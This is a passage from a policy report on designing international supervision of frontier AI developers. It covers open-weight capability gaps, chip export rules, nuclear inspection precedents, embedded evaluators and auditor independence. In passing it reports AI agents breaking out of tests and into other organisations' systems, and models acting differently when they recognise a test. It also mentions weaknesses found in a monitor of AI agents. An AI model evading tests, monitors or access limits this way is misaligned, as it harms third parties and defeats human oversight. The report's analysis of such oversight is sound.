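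*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate, using a general capability index. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports one of the longest, from CAISI, the American testing office. CAISI later assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, more favourably. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figures.

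| Source | What it measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, general index | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 |
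| The Decoder, citing CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's four-month estimate counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the gap grows to six months. The real gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies with closed models sometimes do not release their best ones. But AISI probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it did not adjust its tests to get their best performance.

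The gap may soon widen. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and Moonshot both face delays, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai may delay the release of GLM-5.5 from November 2026 to 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

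### The limit on useful delays

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, because people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before criminals can download an equivalent. If open-weight developers are normally six months behind and an oversight body delays a closed model that is ready for release, the delay can use up this time.

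| Delay | How others catch up | Supervised release | Open-weight equivalent | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either way | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| 3 months | Through their own research | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months |
| 3 months | By learning from the released model | Month 3 | Month 9 | 6 months |
| 9 months | Through their own research | Month 9 | Month 6 | None |

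If other developers catch up through their own research, the open-weight equivalent arrives in month 6 whatever the body decides. A three-month delay halves the defenders' head start, and a nine-month delay gives criminals the capability first. The body could avoid much of this by letting trusted defenders use the model during the delay, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

The result changes if the other developers depend on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. They cannot start until they have access to the more capable model, so delaying it delays them too. According to The Business Times, Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation by Chinese companies. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation. The truth probably lies between the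 two cases in the table, so delaying a model would delay its open-weight equivalent by a shorter time.

A few months can still be valuable if the developer uses them to correct dangerous behaviour in its own model, but they may not be enough for the rest of the world to prepare. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A hospital that takes a year to update its computers gains little from an extra three months' warning.

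### Closing the open-weight route

A market-access condition could reduce legitimate use of an unapproved open-weight model, because cloud companies could stop offering it and most large businesses would obey a ban. The condition would not stop criminals from downloading the model, and it would deny the model to people who use it for defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The same article reports that the White House's voluntary reviews do not yet cover open models.

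Chips offer more control because a developer needs them before it has anything to publish. Under the American rule that took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, a data centre that already has chips also needs permission to begin providing this much computing power to Chinese companies.

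Having only 750 chips would slow a developer but not stop it. If each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them could train a model the size of Kimi K2.5 in about seven and a half months. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The rule could therefore lengthen the gap and give a supervisor more time, although Chinese developers can also use chips in China, and Moonshot plans to ask Chinese manufacturers about training on theirs. The rule also abolished an older export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

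The American rule is also a weak tool for safety supervision because it does not offer Chinese developers easier access to chips in return for passing safety tests. Its purpose is to protect American security interests. By contrast, a shipowner can end a detention by repairing the ship, and Thailand could regain its rating by reforming its regulator. An international body could offer easier access to chips in return for passing tests, as Belfield proposes, but only if the United States were willing to sell more chips to companies it regards as rivals.

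### Threats to leave a market

A developer might threaten to withdraw its model from the countries a strict body covers. The credibility of that threat depends on how much of the developer's revenue comes from those countries and what the body demands. If the body delays a release only in its own market, and the delay is shorter than the model's commercial life, the developer earns more by waiting than by leaving.

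Leaving becomes more attractive if the body requires developers to delay a model's release worldwide in exchange for access to its market. Suppose a model will earn steady revenue for 12 months, and 20% of it comes from the body's market. Leaving that market would cost the developer 2.4 months of worldwide revenue (20% of 12), so it would accept a worldwide delay of up to 2.4 months and leave rather than wait longer. If the body covered markets that provided 60% of the revenue, the limit would rise to 7.2 months. Putting more markets under one body could therefore make it much harder to defy without giving it any new legal powers.

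The calculation assumes that delayed sales are lost and that compliance costs nothing else. A developer would tolerate less delay if its model would soon be out of date. The Korea Times reported that Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth place within about two months. Both limits would halve if a model's commercial life were six months instead of twelve.

In Europe, developers have seemed more willing to withhold a product for a while than to leave the market. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to go. That spring OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the privacy regulator, and restored it about a month later with new privacy measures. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable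 regulatory environment. Withholding one model costs a company much less than leaving, and it puts pressure on governments whose businesses want to use the model.

A developer has much less room to threaten its home government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after launch, and Anthropic disabled both models worldwide overnight, TechCentral reports. It restored access two weeks later after negotiating with the government. An international body that the US government supported could make credible demands of American developers, while one it opposed would have to rely on developers wanting access to its members' markets.

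## Inspection and confidential information: the nuclear case

Access to a large market may persuade a developer to admit inspectors, but the inspectors still have to find out what is happening inside the company. Outsiders start at a disadvantage, as Europe's central supervisor did when it took over the supervision of banks that national authorities knew better. Nuclear power has the longest record of international inspection, and many AI proposals borrow from it, but they often merge two jobs that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does very differently. Its inspectors have legal rights to check that countries are not secretly making weapons, but the agency can only advise on reactor safety.

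An AI body would probably need to do both jobs. A developer that concealed a training run would resemble a country hiding plutonium, and one that released a badly tested model would be more like a careless reactor operator.

### Counting nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material and keep accounts of it. IAEA inspectors compare these accounts with records at each site, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

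Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 560 kg left. It should have 600 kg, so 40 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. But if the plant can measure the year's deliveries only to within 1%, measurement error could explain up to 80 kg. Few plants handle this much plutonium, and at an ordinary power station inspectors can count the fuel assemblies instead. At the largest plants they rely heavily on cameras and frequent checks, because the accounts alone cannot show whether any plutonium is really missing.

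If a country cannot or will not explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's board of governors can find it in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the same five countries, including the United States and China, as nuclear powers, and they accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI treaty with a similar exemption would leave out the two countries with most of the frontier developers.

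### Iraq and North Korea

During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear material about twice a year and reported nothing missing. At the same time, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the site they were visiting. The agency discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere. They found large, undeclared machines for enriching uranium. The earlier inspections had revealed very little about the programme because they covered only declared material, and Iraq had not declared the most important work.

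North Korea's declaration was easier to disprove. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Plutonium turns into americium over time, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was separated. The inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years, and American satellite photographs suggested that it was hiding two waste sites.

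The IAEA demanded access to those sites in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze plutonium production from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught the false declaration 13 years before the test, but they could not make other governments act on it.

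The IAEA responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which about 140 countries now apply. It requires them to declare nuclear-related activities, such as making enrichment equipment, even where no nuclear material is present. It also lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. Countries can refuse to sign it, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

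These cases suggest that AI inspectors should have a right to investigate work that a developer has not declared. Inspectors would also need information independent of the company's own reports, as the IAEA needed American satellite images in North Korea. Employees willing to talk might be more useful than satellites, since a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model.

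### Why the IAEA only advises on reactor safety

The IAEA publishes safety standards for reactors and sends review teams to countries that invite them. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, governments report on their own reactors every three years and question one another's reports. Neither the agency nor other governments can order a country to close a dangerous reactor.

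Governments have kept the power to close nuclear plants because a forced closure could cut off a country's electricity, and national regulators usually know their own plants best. Weapons inspections also give each government the assurance it badly wants that its neighbours are not building bombs. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, the IAEA's director general proposed reviewing one in ten reactors, chosen at random, over three years. Member governments agreed only to encourage voluntary reviews.

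An international AI body would probably meet similar resistance if it tried to block a release, especially once governments and hospitals depended on frontier models. It might more easily get permission to check for secret training runs, since the United States and China would each like to know what the other is doing.

### Reactor operators inspecting one another

American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and INPO shares the grade with the company's executives but not with the public. Chief executives also learn at private meetings how their plants compare with others.

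A poor grade can cost an operator money, because the operators' mutual insurer considers it when setting premiums. If damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, federal law also makes every American operator contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $100 million for each reactor an operator owns. Each company therefore has a direct reason to want other companies' reactors to be safe.

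American reactors performed far better after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible to 88%.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American operator joined at the start, so researchers can't compare members with outsiders, which they can do for European banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also stationed inspectors at every plant after the accident and demanded better training and emergency plans. Electricity markets later became more competitive, which rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. Reliable operation is also an imperfect measure of meltdown risk. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, acid ate through about 15 cm of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining roughly 1 cm thick. Neither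 INPO nor the NRC noticed before workers found the hole in 2002.

INPO's influence probably depended on the regulator, the NRC. INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

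The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, extended peer review to almost every commercial reactor operator. Its reviews were originally voluntary. Fukushima's operator was a member, but the reviews focused on how staff ran plants and did not correct the site's weak defences against a tsunami. Members have since agreed to more frequent and wider reviews.

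Copying INPO would be difficult for AI developers. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so engineers who inspected another company's plant could not use what they learned to take its customers. OpenAI engineers inspecting Anthropic would be studying a direct competitor. Developers also have no equivalent of the accident bill that nuclear companies share, and one might gain customers from a rival's disaster.

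### What an AI inspector would need to see

Computing power is the part of AI development most like plutonium. An inspector can count chips and compare their use with what a developer has declared. Belfield proposes remote monitoring in which an auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not reply in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, and an inspector could visit to check whether anyone had tampered with the chip.

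As with plutonium, a small percentage error in accounting for computing can conceal a large amount of it. If inspectors could not account for 5% of the computing in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a developer could run 5,000 chips in secret. At 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, those chips could train a model the size of Kimi K2.5 in about 34 days.

Inspectors can also learn little from computing logs about what a finished model can do. Different inspectors weighing the same plutonium get the same result, but a model's measured ability at hacking depends on the instructions, tools and time that testers give it. Testers who see a model break into a system know it can do so, but if it fails, they may have tested it badly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that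 results are hard to apply outside the settings tested. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

An inspector would therefore want several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | What it can do when testers push it | Abilities the testers fail to draw out |
| The developer's test results | Problems the company already knows about | Tests it never ran |
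| Records of internal use | What the model did in real work | Actions nobody logged or understood |
| Computing logs | Undeclared or unusually large training runs | What the model can do |

Records of internal use are especially valuable for detecting rare behaviour. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of their tests, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth. If each of the first three cases was in a separate transcript, an outsider who ran 1,000 similar tests would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one.

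Inspectors also have to recognise what the records show. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until the July audit. An outside inspector with the same logs might have missed its significance too.

Inspectors also need time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat access to the model, access to information and time as separate, because an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

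The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows how short of time inspectors can be. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An international body that received millions of logs could easily come to depend on AI systems much like the ones it was inspecting.

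### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Developers gave outsiders some of this evidence before the scandals of 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR (2026) also reviewed a section on AI's role in research and development from Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and badly framed.

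On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

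Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove information in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction if it does not reveal what was removed.

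Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic offers two lower levels, and evaluators on the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced, the consultancy Accenture, is also its business partner, which raises a question about Accenture's independence regardless of how much access it has.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison fits METR's access better than its powers. A bank examiner represents an authority that can order changes, while METR can only publish its findings. Anthropic could also end the arrangement.

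### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four evaluators. Each evaluator has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff to make available |
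| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives six weeks for its first assessment. OpenAI gives the evaluators source code, training data and unreleased models where it thinks their task requires them, but they have far less access than an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von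 Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo's terms show how the choice of evidence can affect a conclusion. Apollo can publish a problem reported by an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi also objects that none of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

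Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, staff who saw colleagues fired may hesitate to volunteer information about a problem, and an evaluator would find it hard to tell that they were withholding it.

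Even limited access can be useful. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A developer has good reason to welcome an inspection that lets it fix weaknesses before an agent exploits them, but less reason to welcome evidence that it should delay a profitable release.

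### Britain loses and regains early access

Britain's AI Security Institute missed one important model even before the temporary American block on its early access. It did not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before the launch on 1 September, although it did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute's director told Parliament that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

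Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold other new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the British tests of Astra, unless the Americans had finished testing that model first.

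Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reported on 12 October that the US administration had dropped the request. The same day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access.

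Narayan credited conversations between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles. When Bloomberg asked how long the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. If a close ally with the best-funded testing institute can lose access after an informal request, an international body with Chinese members could hardly count on keeping it. A treaty could make refusing access a breach, but North Korea refused access even though doing so was a breach.

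### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Companies and governments have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. A description of how a model was trained could help a rival catch up, and details of a new hacking technique could help criminals. But an inspector may need these details to judge whether the model is dangerous.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, although Anthropic says it will try to share details when they really matter. The METR team inside Anthropic cannot share its work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. METR (2026) describes further precautions, including mock interviews in which new staff practise deflecting sensitive questions. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased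 model can see its answers.

Reuters reports that negotiators also discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once. Both measures would reduce leaks, but staff would speak less freely in front of a company observer, and an evaluator confined to one developer could not tell whether that developer's precautions were unusually weak. An international body would lose much of its advantage over a company's own auditors if its teams could not compare developers. It could keep separate teams for each company and let a small central group compare their findings, though that group would hold every developer's most sensitive secrets.

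Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with similar conflicts between access and confidentiality. A government can reject a particular IAEA inspector. Under the Additional Protocol, it can also cover sensitive equipment or restrict a visit to protect commercial secrets, but it must still let the agency do enough to provide credible assurance that nothing illegal is happening. Even the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

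From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could confirm that a sealed container held more than a certain amount of weapons plutonium without revealing how much. They never put it into regular use. An AI equivalent would run a confidential test on a model and release only the result. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a secure test of this kind in which Google could not see the evaluator's questions. The secrecy protects the test as well as the model, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

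A sealed test works best when everyone agrees on what to measure. Plutonium has a known signature, but a model's most dangerous ability may be one that nobody thought to test for. An inspector who received only "pass" or "fail" could not follow up on a strange answer or try a different approach. Sealed tests could therefore handle routine checks between governments that distrust each other, and a smaller group of inspectors could be allowed to see more when a result looked suspicious.

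## Who appoints and pays the supervisor

Inspectors with full access may still write a lenient report if the company chose them, pays them or might one day hire them. A company that appoints its own inspector can drop one that finds too many problems, so lenient inspectors get more business. Career prospects have a less predictable effect. An inspector who wants a job at OpenAI could try to please the company or to impress it with a thorough inspection. The American states whose bank examiners most often moved into finance supervised banks more strictly than the others.

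Suppose a testing firm makes $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, publishing it costs the firm $3 million on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $60 million to outweigh that loss. Reliably rechecking one report in five would lower that threshold to $15 million. If the developer could not dismiss the firm, the firm would have no reason to lie to keep the contract.

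### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 a court order has required highly polluting plants there to submit an annual audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution in the plant's air and water, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

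Plants chose and paid their auditors, though the rules otherwise looked strict. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. For the lower amount, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

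The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks during the audits | None | Engineers remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
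| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran unannounced checks on plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit for particulates (soot and dust), with most readings just below it. The unannounced checks found 59% above the limit.

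The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more violations at those under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come only from more honest auditors signing up.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator punished extreme violations much more severely. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the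 estimated reduction, but Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment cannot show which part of the reform worked, because every plant in the reformed group got all the changes. Reported pollution fell during the first year and jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which is some evidence for paying auditors for accuracy, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, because auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were fairly likely.

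Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, with plants paying a fixed fee. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, says it was influential partly because courts were already monitoring pollution regulation and because industry and auditors agreed that the old system had failed. Frontier developers have not said the same about their own auditors.

### Choosing auditors for AI

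The White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor, as Gujarat's old system did. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as a strength because it avoids government licensing, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. But someone would first have to discover the breach. Gujarat's regulator could already punish dishonest auditors, yet they still falsified more than a quarter of readings.

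*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a system closer to Gujarat's reformed one. Government examiners would do all the checking at first. If enough capable private verifiers emerged, a developer would eventually choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. A large disagreement between two examinations would trigger a review, similar to Gujarat's repeat checks.

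These checks would be harder to interpret for AI, because a model's results depend so much on how testers examine it. Paying evaluators to match a second team's results could encourage them to copy those results. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while few organisations can test frontier models well. Assignments might have to last several years, since new evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems. The experiment is strong evidence that a company should not choose its own checker, but we can infer little from it about how large the benefit would be for AI.

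### One body to lobby

An international body could reduce capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve the firms it supervises. It would have weaker ties to any one developer than a national authority has, and the loss of one national champion would matter less to it. But a developer would also gain more by capturing it. If lenient treatment is worth $100 million a year in each of five markets, a developer could justify spending up to $100 million a year to win over one national supervisor, and up to $500 million a year to win over a single supervisor for all five. Replacing national supervisors with an international body therefore reduces capture only if the body's greater independence outweighs developers' greater incentive to influence it.

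Capture is most likely to produce leniency where the harm falls on people outside the industry. The two developers in the earlier example would both vote for a rule that made them wait, because each earns more if neither releases early. Established companies might even support expensive rules to keep out new competitors. But neither developer would vote for a longer delay that cost them 10 each, even though it would spare outsiders a loss of 100.

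### How FINRA works

The main model for an industry-funded AI supervisor is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,300 American securities firms. It writes rules, examines firms and punishes those that break the rules. A firm that wants to sell securities to the public normally has to join and pay fees based mainly on its revenue, staff and trading. The firm cannot dismiss FINRA after a bad examination, the way a plant in Gujarat could dismiss its auditor. It can influence FINRA only through the industry's collective role in running it.

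The industry has a substantial role in governing FINRA. According to FINRA, its board has 22 seats: 10 for the industry, 11 for members of the public with no material business ties to it, and one for FINRA's chief executive. Public governors outnumber industry governors by one but make up only half the board. The board can have up to 25 seats, with the additional seats going to the public (FINRA, *Election Notice*, 2026). Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, mid-sized and large firms. Governors serve three-year terms, generally no more than two in a row. The board's chair is the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a firm FINRA oversees (FINRA, 2026).

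The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and inspects its work. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Securities Regulation* (2024) that the SEC began 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The inspections covered subjects such as conflicts of interest and the transparency of FINRA's governance.

The public can learn little from these inspections, because the SEC treats its findings as sensitive and GAO left them out of the public report. The SEC also could not assess how promptly FINRA fixed its more serious faults, because SEC inspectors had recorded no faults at the relevant level in fiscal 2023. FINRA may have had no such faults, or the inspectors may have missed them. Financial Planning's *SEC blocks details of FINRA exams, again* says GAO's reviews may be the only regular independent view of this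 oversight. After an earlier GAO review in 2021, a former FINRA enforcement official called the SEC's oversight "a little loose" but saw no gap in FINRA's own examinations, according to InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*.

Research on financial advisers gives a mixed picture of FINRA's results. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA could have barred more of these advisers. But the study did not compare FINRA with a government agency doing the same job, so it cannot show that self-regulation made supervision more lenient.

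### Should AI have a FINRA?

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed something similar that month.

Thomas (2026) makes the most detailed case for supervision by an industry body in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Engineers who can test frontier models cost about $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets agencies pay civil servants. Thomas argues that an industry body could hire them, and could write rules faster than an agency because it would know the technology better. If it delayed, a government supervisor could write the rules instead. The law professor Kevin Frazier also argues that the government lacks the capacity to detect the risks or judge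 developers' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

Thomas accepts that capture is a danger and proposes several protections. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so it would not depend on any one developer. Developers would also have some reason to support enforcement, because each would want its rivals inspected.

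Some of these protections have weaknesses. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the independent ones, which would let the industry reject anyone it expected to be strict. Google both supplies computing power and develops frontier models, so under a levy on suppliers it would still help fund the body. Developers would also lend engineers to the committees that draft the rules, and those engineers would presumably expect to return to their employers.

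In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to credit ratings, where the company issuing a bond pays the agency that rates it. Duflo and colleagues cite evidence that this arrangement may influence ratings. A comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

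Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a majority of public governors may not be enough, because their interests can shift over time. They would ban industry money from setting safety standards and have public-interest institutions run the evaluations. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment and commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

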